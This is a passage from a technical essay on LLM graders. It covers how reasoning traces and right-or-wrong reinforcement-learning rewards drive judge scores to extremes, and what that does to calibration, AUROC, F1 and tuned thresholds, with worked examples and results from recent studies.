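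- Mean score: 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692
- Total variance: 0.692 × 0.308 = 0.213
- Variance within runs: 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.020
- Variance between runs: 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.02)² = 0.194

About 91% of the variance comes from differences between traces. Someone who runs this grader once sees 0.98 or 0.02 and cannot tell that the average is 0.69. A grader that gave 0.69 directly, without a trace, would have the same total variance, but a single run would show all of it.

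The equation holds for every grader, so it can't show that a particular grader is still uncertain. If all ten traces conclude "fail", the mean is 0.98 and repeated runs reveal no uncertainty. The mean over traces need not equal the score the grader would have given without reasoning, and neither has to be calibrated. Uncertainty has moved from the individual scores to the variation between runs only if scores are extreme after each trace and traces sometimes disagree.

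There is good evidence that scores are extreme after each reasoning trace. One example is the narrower score distributions that Wang and colleagues found, which they attribute to the model committing to one of the traces it could have written. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) worked with reasoning graders that could prefer either of two texts or declare a tie. They describe the probabilities of the three verdicts as sharply peaked once the grader has written a trace. Weighting each run by its probability therefore added little, so they counted votes instead. Asking the model for its confidence didn't help either, because the model almost always reported high confidence.

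In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) sampled several reasoning traces per question on question-answering tasks and found that models sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. This happened less often with their training method, which also rewards well-calibrated confidence.

Reasoning text can also sway a verdict when it accompanies the answer under review. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), nine graders checked answers to factual questions with and without a reasoning chain. Only 35.6% of the answers were correct. With the chain, eight of the nine graders accepted more answers. Qwen3-8B went from accepting 63.8% to 93.6%, and the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted rose from 36.8% to 58.4%. Stronger graders were swayed less. GPT-4o went from accepting 51.8% to 56.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.1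 accepted fewer answers with the chain. The graders gave verdicts without scores, so the result is only about how easily reasoning text sways a verdict.

Scores can still rank items after the reasoning trace has committed to an answer. Damani and colleagues also tested the average token probability of the written answer as a confidence score. It was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, which they attribute to the model committing to an answer while it reasons. Yet its correctness AUROC was 0.72, the highest of the methods they compared on the questions used for training. Scores as close as 0.98 and 0.995 can still rank answers. However, Chegini and colleagues' results show that this ranking can fail at strict thresholds, where a grader needs it most.

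### Rewards for the right verdict alone

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program rewards each attempt, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. For problems with a known answer, the reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Such a reward favours extreme token probabilities. Suppose that traces concluding "fail" are right 80% of the time, and the grader then writes FAIL with probability a. Its expected reward is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a, which is highest at a = 1. A grader with a = 0.8 would receive an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.8 for one that always followed the trace. Training on labels with the usual logarithmic loss instead favours a = 0.8, which matches how often the traces are right, because the expected loss, −0.8 log a − 0.2 log(1 − a), is lowest there.

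Unless something in training rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on outputs with the right answer, which is enough to make the verdict extreme. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that every such model puts all its probability on a single complete output, including the trace. That claim is too strong, because if several traces lead to the right answer, a model can spread its probability over them and earn the same reward.

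The argument doesn't cover stated confidence, the number a model writes next to its verdict. If the reward doesn't depend on that number, training gives the model no incentive to make it accurate, but doesn't directly push it up either. Experiments are needed to show how it changes.

Ma and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards did raise confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

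Two other experiments seem to disagree about whether this kind of training hurts calibration. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to make the questions uncertain. They measured the model's stated confidence before and after training. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples and measured confidence as the token probability of the final decision. One of their tasks was to decide whether a prompt is safe, which is a grader's job.

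The table gives the results before and after training, as percentages. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 53 → 37 | 93 → 100 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 40 → 46 | 93 → 100 |
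| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on OpenAI's moderation set | 81.8 → 88.8 | 17.3 → 10.7 | 99.1 → 99.5 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on XSTest | 83.6 → 86.2 | 15.5 → 13.5 | 99.0 → 99.8 |

ECE improved in three of the four tests and worsened in one, but the last column rose in all four. Damani and colleagues' model apparently ended up stating full confidence for almost every answer. Its correctness AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the value a constant score would give. Accuracy rose enough on HotpotQA to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it barely changed on the other datasets, so the gap widened there. In the moderation test, confidence was already close to 1 before training, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in ECE to higher accuracy.

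*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found a similar split in results averaged over three models. Training with right-or-wrong rewards improved ECE by 5.2% on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 32.1%, but worsened it by 9.0% on other datasets, where accuracy rose by only 0.3%. AUROC improved by 5.5% on HotpotQA, so this training doesn't always worsen the ordering of the scores.

Yaldiz and colleagues also trained the same models directly on the labels. Qwen3-8B then had an ECE of 3.9% on the moderation set and almost the same accuracy as with reinforcement learning (88.1%). This fits the argument about the two objectives, but the models trained on labels answered immediately, while those trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first. The reasoning trace could therefore account for part of the difference in calibration.

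The training algorithm can also push scores outward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to what actually happened. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability is honest. Models trained with GRPO, an algorithm often used to train reasoning models, still gave extreme probabilities. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

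Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose that 70% of items of a certain kind are bad, and that a grader gives one of them a 0.8 probability of being bad in one run and 0.9 in another. If the item is bad, the reward for 0.9 is 0.12 higher than for 0.8. If it is good, the reward for 0.9 is 0.69 lower. On average, the reward for 0.8 is therefore 0.125 higher. But in a group of two, the division turns any difference into +1 for the better guess and −1 for the worse one. The 0.9 then receives +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training moves the grader towards 0.9.

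Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 kinds of question and 99 possible answers, from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO drove the answer to 0.01 for every kind of question with a true probability below 0.5 and to 0.99 for every kind above it. ECE was 0.239 with GRPO, 0.002 when they left out the division, and 0.005 or less with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO. Class AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.82 because GRPO had merged probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.9 into one value. Accuracy was 0.75 with every algorithm. Qwen3-4B behaved similarly when trained to predict the results of gene experiments, with an ECE of 0.29 under GRPO and at most 0.04 under the alternatives.

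The experiments by Ma et al., Yaldiz et al. and Damani et al. all used GRPO or a variant of it. They show that a common way to train reasoning models leaves confidence near the top of the scale, but they don't show how much of this comes from the right-or-wrong reward itself.

A model that starts out with extreme confidence is also hard to correct. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from the models before training, they found no well-calibrated traces for reinforcement learning to favour. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same obstacle for stated confidence. A model that almost always writes the same few numbers seldom tries others, so a reward for honest numbers has few alternatives to reinforce. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration,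 so developers have to train for it.

Right-or-wrong scoring may also explain why graders ignore a middle option that their instructions offer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave graders claims with evidence on both sides, and its prompt explained in detail a verdict for conflicting evidence. Four recent models still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of these claims. In one case, a panel of three graders rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence included an exception for patients with lung disease. Their average confidence was 0.96. When asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong this way. Xu mentions a possible explanation from earlier research but did not test it. Accuracy-based training and testing may lead to these verdicts because they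 treat an admission of uncertainty like a wrong answer.

Training can't fully explain the change when a user turns reasoning on. Chegini and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so the weights were identical. Even ordinary models lost recall when prompted to reason. Training may affect how strongly a trace favors one answer, but the score changes only if the model produces a trace.

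### Saturation without a trace

Some models state extreme confidence whether they reason or not. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested this in seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Six were ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, and one was a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and then stated its confidence as a percentage. Cacioli registered the predictions and analysis in April 2026, before running the study, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

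On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of 95 or higher, and the share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% between models. The prediction was more than 60%. Several of these models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two of them never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

Cacioli also screened the models with a test adapted from personality questionnaires, where psychologists use it to detect people who give the same response to everything. A model fails if more than 95% of its confidence scores are on the same side of 50, or if it gives at least 95% of its wrong answers a confidence of 50 or more. Cacioli predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven did.

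Correctness AUROC was nevertheless between 0.527 and 0.683, slightly better than chance. The few answers below the ceiling were wrong more often, but most pairs of answers had nearly the same confidence. Confidence also correlated with question difficulty, at 0.50 on average across the models. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models have some information about their own uncertainty that their stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect. In the reasoning model, confidence tended to be lower after longer traces (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty), so it wasn't completely fixed there either.

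The study tested one simple request for a number, always took the model's most likely output, and used trivia questions instead of grading tasks. A second prompt with ten verbal categories disrupted the answers themselves, and five models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli notes that other researchers found more graded confidence in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. The results therefore apply to small models with a bare prompt, but they show that a model's scores can saturate without the model writing a reasoning trace.

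Larger ordinary models also tend to reuse a few high values. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose from ten confidence levels, each covering a tenth of the scale. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of its answers.

This tendency probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Later training could make models overconfident.

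*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by asking the same questions in different words. It split each model's variance as in the derivation above, with rewordings in place of traces. A larger share of the variance lay between rewordings in the chat model than in the base model. Chat tuning thus seems to have a similar effect to reasoning, since some of the uncertainty is visible only when the user rewords the question. This evidence comes from a single pair of old models.

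A rigid output format, another possible cause, can't explain the change that Chegini and colleagues saw, because their graders filled in the same output line in both modes. Similarly, any cause that affects both modes equally can explain why a grader's confidence is high to begin with, but not why reasoning moves it further.

### When the certainty is deserved

A grader that learns something about an item should become more certain. Suppose that half of 100 answers contain an unsupported claim. A grader that can't tell them apart gives each one a score of 0.5. It then reasons, checks the documents, and gives 50 answers a score of 0.9 and the other 50 a score of 0.1. If 45 of the first 50 and 5 of the others really are bad, the new scores are perfectly calibrated. The middle of the scale is now empty, and the Brier score has improved from 0.25 to:

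0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

The whole gain of 0.16 is resolution, by the Brier score decomposition given earlier. The lost scores carried no information because every answer had the same middle value.

The same scores would be much less useful if the verdicts were right only 70% of the time. The Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than giving every answer 0.5. With more errors, the extreme scores would do worse than that constant. A histogram would look the same in both cases, with 50 scores at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1, so telling them apart requires checking how often the grader is wrong when its score is extreme.

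The trained safety model in Chegini and colleagues' study fails this test on some datasets. On HarmBench, it wrongly flagged 44.1% of the safe responses. With the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught only 0.4% of the unsafe responses. At least one safe response in twenty must therefore have scored as high as almost all the unsafe ones, so the highest scores didn't show which responses were unsafe.

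The safety model was wrong 19.4% of the time on average across all nine safety sets, which also looks too high for its scores to be calibrated. A calibrated grader is wrong on at most 10% of verdicts with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and on at most 50% of the rest. An error rate of 19.4% therefore rules out calibration if more than about 77% of the scores were in those outer ranges. Chegini and colleagues report that most of them were, but give no exact share.

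Lynx-8B, the hallucination detector, shows the opposite on CovidQA, where most of its certainty was justified. After reasoning, it was right 95.7% of the time and caught 93.6% of the unsupported answers at a false positive rate of 3%. Its certainty was not justified on DROP, which tests reading comprehension, because it was right only 65.7% of the time and caught 12.4% of the unsupported answers at the same false positive rate.

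Jayarao and colleagues found that graders are more consistent when they reason, but this is weaker evidence that their certainty is justified. A grader may be consistent because it ignores distractions, which would justify more certainty, or because it makes the same mistake every time.

### Why studies of reasoning and calibration disagree

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves stated confidence, while Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, report that reasoning models are overconfident and become more so when they reason longer. The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their findings do, and both studied models that answer questions, not graders.

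Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same families on six sets of questions. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination they used. More accurate answers don't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher correctness AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results to three decimals on every dataset, which looks like a copying error and makes the Qwen3 comparisons doubtful.

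The ordinary models in this study also reasoned step by step. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of trace, and what distinguishes reasoning models is that they try alternatives, check their work and turn back. To find out which part mattered, the team had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of one reasoning model and then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

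| Trace | ECE | Correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Calibration was worst when the trace contained only steps in favour of the final answer. This supports the explanation that the text of the trace determines the score, and suggests that a trace can also preserve doubt if it includes objections. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning. For example, GLM-4's ECE on the trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

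Without hedges, the model became more overconfident but ranked its answers better. It used almost only two values, 95% and 65%, and was usually right when it gave 95% and wrong when it gave 65%. Fewer distinct scores therefore don't always mean a worse ordering, since two values that separate right answers from wrong ones can carry more information than many values that separate them poorly.

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but no ordinary models. The reasoning models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than an ordinary one. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested also rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

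The effect of longer reasoning depends on the questions. On graduate-level science questions, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose more. Thinking longer can help solve a problem but seldom supplies a missing fact, so confidence on SimpleQA can grow without a matching gain in accuracy. Averaged over all the datasets, longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, which the study's summary leaves out.

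Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so both models became more confident in their mistakes. But this selection leaves out all the questions that longer reasoning corrected, and it doesn't show whether confidence in right answers rose by more.

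ECE itself contributes to the disagreement. If a model always states about 90% confidence, its ECE falls whenever its accuracy gets closer to 90%, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found this pattern across datasets. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was close to −1 for three of the models and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four. Studies will therefore tend to find better calibration on questions that reasoning helps to solve and worse calibration on questions it can't solve.

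A more recent comparison shows both effects. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Reasoning reduced ECE from 0.741 to 0.474, a large improvement, but the model was still severely overconfident. Average confidence fell from 0.847 to 0.761. If the model was overconfident throughout, the drop in confidence accounts for about a third of the improvement in ECE, and higher accuracy for the rest.

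The kind of score also matters. Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both used stated confidence, which held up better under reasoning than token probabilities did in Chegini and colleagues' safety test. A number that the model writes after weighing its answer can reflect doubts in the trace, while the probability of the verdict word mostly reflects how clearly the trace stated its conclusion.

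Reasoning does not always lead to overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. These models had not had the later training that rewards correct answers, so extreme scores are more likely to come from reasoning combined with that training than from reasoning alone.

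## What happens to AUROC, F1 and the tuned threshold?

AUROC and the best attainable F1 depend only on the order of the scores. Clustering at the extremes therefore harms them only if it makes items tie or changes their order. Suppose a grader scores ten answers by the probability that they contain an unsupported claim, and five of them do:

- Positives (with an unsupported claim): 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35
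- Negatives (without one): 0.65, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05

The three highest positives outscore all five negatives, the positive at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.35 outscores three. So 22 of the 25 positive-negative pairs are in the right order, and class AUROC is 0.88. F1 peaks at 0.83 when the user flags everything scored 0.35 or higher, which catches all five positives with two false alarms. A user who can't accept any false alarms can set the threshold at 0.70 and still catch three of the five positives.

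If the grader instead returns 1 for every score above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, four positives and the negative at 0.65 get a 1. AUROC drops to 0.80. Every threshold between 0 and 1 flags the same five answers, so F1 is 0.80 at all of them. The user can no longer flag any positive without also flagging that negative, because no positive scores higher.

### A score with only two values

The AUROC of a two-valued score follows directly from its true positive rate, t, and its true negative rate, s (the share of negatives it doesn't flag). A random positive gets a 1 with probability t, and a random negative gets a 0 with probability s, so the pair is in the right order with probability ts. The two tie if both get a 1, with probability t(1 − s), or both get a 0, with probability (1 − t)s. With half credit for ties:

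AUROC = ts + ½[t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s] = ½(t + s)

In the example, both rates are 0.8, so AUROC is 0.8 as well.

With the original scores, the ROC curve rises straight up from the bottom left corner to a true positive rate of 60%, because the first three flagged answers are all positives. It then runs right to a false positive rate of 20%, up to 80%, right to 40%, up to 100%, and level to the right edge. The two-valued score has just one point, at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. Straight lines join it to the bottom left corner, where the user flags nothing, and to the top right, where the user flags everything. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes this way of joining the points. The straight lines cut off the corners of the original curve's steps, which removes 0.08 of the area under it.

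A user can reach other points on those lines only by choosing at random which answers to flag. Flagging a random quarter of the answers with a score of 1 gives, on average, a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 20%. The original scores allowed a true positive rate of 60% with no false positives.

However, the point at 20% and 80% lies on both curves, so a user who wants that mix of catches and false alarms loses nothing by relying on verdicts. The gap in AUROC measures the lost choice of other thresholds and is a poor guide to how good the verdicts are. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in models that decline to answer some questions. A model trained to decline has one fixed answer rate, while a threshold on confidence allows any rate, so the paper compares error rates at the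 same answer rate. For graders, the equivalent is to compare recall at the false positive rate of the verdicts.

### Extreme scores with their order intact

Multiplying the log-odds of the ten scores by five makes the scores more extreme without changing their order. A score p becomes p⁵/(p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵). The positive at 0.70 moves to 0.986, the negative at 0.65 to 0.957, and the positive at 0.35 to 0.043. Eight of the ten scores are now below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the grader would look almost always certain in a histogram.

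AUROC is still 0.88 because the ranking hasn't changed. The best F1 is still 0.83, but the threshold that reaches it has moved from 0.35 to 0.043. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 with a suitable threshold.

Rounding these extreme scores to one decimal lowers AUROC from 0.88 to 0.76. The three highest positives and one negative all become 1.0, while the lowest positive and three negatives become 0.0. Six pairs that were in the right order are now ties. Each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the total falls from 22 to 19 out of 25. Rounding to two decimals would have kept AUROC at 0.88. An evaluator who stores token probabilities with too few digits can therefore lower the measured AUROC without any change in the grader.

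| Version of the ten scores | AUROC | Best F1 | Positives caught with no false alarm | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.14 |
| Log-odds multiplied by five | 0.88 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.19 |
| The same, rounded to one decimal | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Cut to 0 or 1 at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.20 |

Cutting the scores to two values lowers AUROC less than rounding them does. The cut produces eight ties instead of six, but two of them replace pairs that were in the wrong order, such as the positive at 0.60 and the negative at 0.65. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so each of these two adds half a pair to the total. Ties lower AUROC only if the grader's order among the tied items was better than chance.

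The Brier score gets worse as soon as the scores become extreme, before any of them tie, because two items now have scores near the wrong end of the scale. Those scores mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. Dividing the log-odds by five would restore the original scores, but once items tie, no fitted mapping can separate them.

### Measured losses from using the verdict alone

Real graders can lose much more than the example does. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three ordinary models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judge their own answers with YES or NO. Gulati and Wunder computed class AUROC, with right answers as positives, once from the verdict and once from the probability of YES at the same point in the same run. The last column gives the share of probabilities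 within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

| Grader and problems | AUROC of the verdict | AUROC of the token probability | Scores near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 68% |

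Qwen's verdicts on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.582, so by the formula for two-valued scores, their true positive and true negative rates add up to 1.164. If Qwen accepted nearly every right answer, it rejected only about one in six wrong ones. The verdicts were close to useless for finding mistakes, but Qwen's token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 87% of the time.

This happened even though 96% of Qwen's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Two answers rarely had exactly the same score. The 1,319 answers had 137 different scores, and the most common score was shared by 58 answers. Most of the useful ordering was among scores that would look identical in a histogram, as with the extreme scores in the ten-item example.

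The result doesn't necessarily hold for reasoning models. Chegini and colleagues found that token probabilities detect fewer positives at a 1% false positive rate after the model writes a reasoning trace.

### Ties when the grader has to pick one answer

Ties are especially harmful when a user wants the best of several similar answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible values and gave both answers in a pair the same score in 67% of comparisons, while the reference scores tied in 16%.

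If the top answers tie, the user must choose among them at random. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A grader that ties all four gives an expected quality of 0.74, the same as choosing without a grader. The study measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a grader achieves. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts.

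When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting every tie as a coin flip lowers this to 55.2%. A grader that never tied but stayed at 67.6% would still disagree with the reference on nearly a third of pairs.

The study tested whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart by having it compare pairs directly. Across 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of the direct comparisons in which it made a choice. The model could therefore often identify the better answer even when its written scores were tied.

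The size of the gain is less certain. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which makes recovery look better. When the study compared all pairs among four answers and accounted for token use, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Better graders also had less to recover. On a smaller sample, for example, GPT-5.2 reached 69.4% recovery with separate scores. The study didn't vary reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused GPT-5's ties.

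Graders also often give tied scores when they don't reason first. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, turned reasoning off in three open models and had them score 15,406 answers, about four per prompt, in several formats. The top score was tied for 77% to 78% of the prompts with an accept-or-reject verdict, 60% to 66% with a scale from 1 to 5, and 40% to 47% with a scale from 0 to 100. The two better graders picked a best answer for about 51% of the prompts with verdicts and 61% to 62% with the finest scale. The rate for random choice was as high as 36% because several answers often shared the top reference score.

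Gondara and colleagues then trained 66 small models on answers selected in different ways. Answers chosen by a grader were better training data than randomly selected ones, but there was no reliable difference between scoring formats. In all 12 comparisons, models trained on answers selected by verdict did slightly worse than those trained on answers selected with the 1-to-5 scale, but most of the differences were smaller than the gap of about 0.03 to 0.05 in win rate that the test could detect. Training data may only need good answers, with less benefit from picking the very best one.

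Breaking a tie can also put the two attempts in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports 100 repeated judgements of the same pair of attempts at a task, one of them correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, the grader scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The mean of the five scores, weighted by the grader's probabilities, never tied and ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, the improvement is from 56 to 69, which is much smaller than the increase from 12 to 69.

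### Where F1 puts the threshold

Users often choose a threshold by trying many values on labelled examples and keeping the one with the highest F1. Suppose someone has flagged m items, TP of them positive, out of P positives in total. The formula for F1 then simplifies to 2TP/(m + P). Flagging one more item with probability s of being positive changes the expected value to:

2(TP + s) / (m + 1 + P)

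This is an improvement if (TP + s)(m + P) is larger than TP(m + P + 1), which simplifies to:

s > TP / (m + P) = F1 / 2

Flagging another item raises F1 as long as its probability of being positive is above half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove the exact version of this rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is half the best attainable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5 because F1 can't exceed 1. If the scores aren't calibrated, the rule applies to the actual share of positives at each score, so the threshold can lie anywhere on the scale.

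*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. It also shows that the best threshold for a related measure is half the precision. The best threshold therefore depends on the measure as well as the grader, and a user concerned with the harm done by each false alarm has no reason to use the threshold that maximizes F1.

Oddly, the rule makes the decision to flag an item depend on the rest of the batch. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the user should flag the item. If there are many other items and they all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67, so the user should flag only items above 0.33, which excludes this one.

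A grader that can't tell positive items from negative ones can still have a high F1. Its F1 is highest when the user flags every item, which gives about 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate, the share of items that are positive. That is 0.67 if half the items are positive and 0.97 if 94% are.

Averaging F1 over many categories can hide such behaviour. Lipton and colleagues assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and tuned a threshold for each term to maximise average F1. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles. A team that uses one grader to look for dozens of rare kinds of failure and averages the F1 scores could have the same problem.

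### Flat curves and lucky thresholds

For a calibrated grader with a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold belongs at 0.4. Clustering at the extremes leaves few items there. Suppose a team tunes the threshold on 200 labelled answers, half of them positive, and gets these scores:

| | Below 0.05 | Between | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Negatives | 89 | 3 | 8 |

F1 stays between 0.88 and 0.91 for every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95, no matter how the six answers in the middle are ordered. That can be an advantage, because picking 0.3 instead of 0.6 does little harm. But the user also can't trade false alarms for catches by moving the threshold within that range.

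A search for the highest F1 will still return one precise threshold, such as 0.37, but six answers determine it. With 200 answers, the sampling error in F1 is about 0.02, roughly as large as the differences in F1 between thresholds, so a search on another 200 answers might return 0.08 or 0.81.

The ten-item example has the same weakness. Its scores add up to 5, the actual number of positives. If we treat each score as a true probability, the rule puts the threshold at about 0.38, which excludes the positive scored 0.35 and gives an F1 of 0.73 on the actual labels. The tuned threshold of 0.35 gets 0.83 because the answer with that score happened to be a positive.

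Lipton and colleagues call this effect a winner's curse, since the threshold that does best on the labelled data may have done so by luck. The effect is worst when positives are rare. For example, suppose a grader gives random scores to 1,000 items, 10 of which are positive. Flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02, the best to expect from this grader on new data. But if the item with the highest score happens to be positive, flagging it alone gives 0.18. A strict threshold can beat flagging everything if even one of the top 90 items is positive, which happens in about 61% of such samples. Tuning then selects a strict threshold that does worse on new items.

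Fitted thresholds can still help when a grader ranks items well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of AI alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. On the 16 whose labels came from a language model, F1 rose from 0.767 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.819 with a threshold fitted on ten labelled items, and to 0.825 with cross-validation, in which the threshold for each half of the data is fitted on the other half. The best threshold on these benchmarks was 0.35. The median gain from cross-validation was 0.052, with a confidence interval that starts at zero.

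Some of the largest gains are misleading. On one benchmark with nine negatives and a base rate of 0.94, the fitted threshold raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.969, which is the same score that flagging every item would have given.

### When positives become rarer or more common

A team often tunes a grader on a balanced set of examples and then uses it where problems are rare. If the positives and negatives look the same in both settings, the true and false positive rates don't change, and neither does AUROC, but precision, F1 and the best threshold do.

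Suppose the grader from the ten-item example keeps its rates on 1,000 new answers, only 50 of which contain an unsupported claim. The results are:

| Threshold | Catches | False alarms | F1 |
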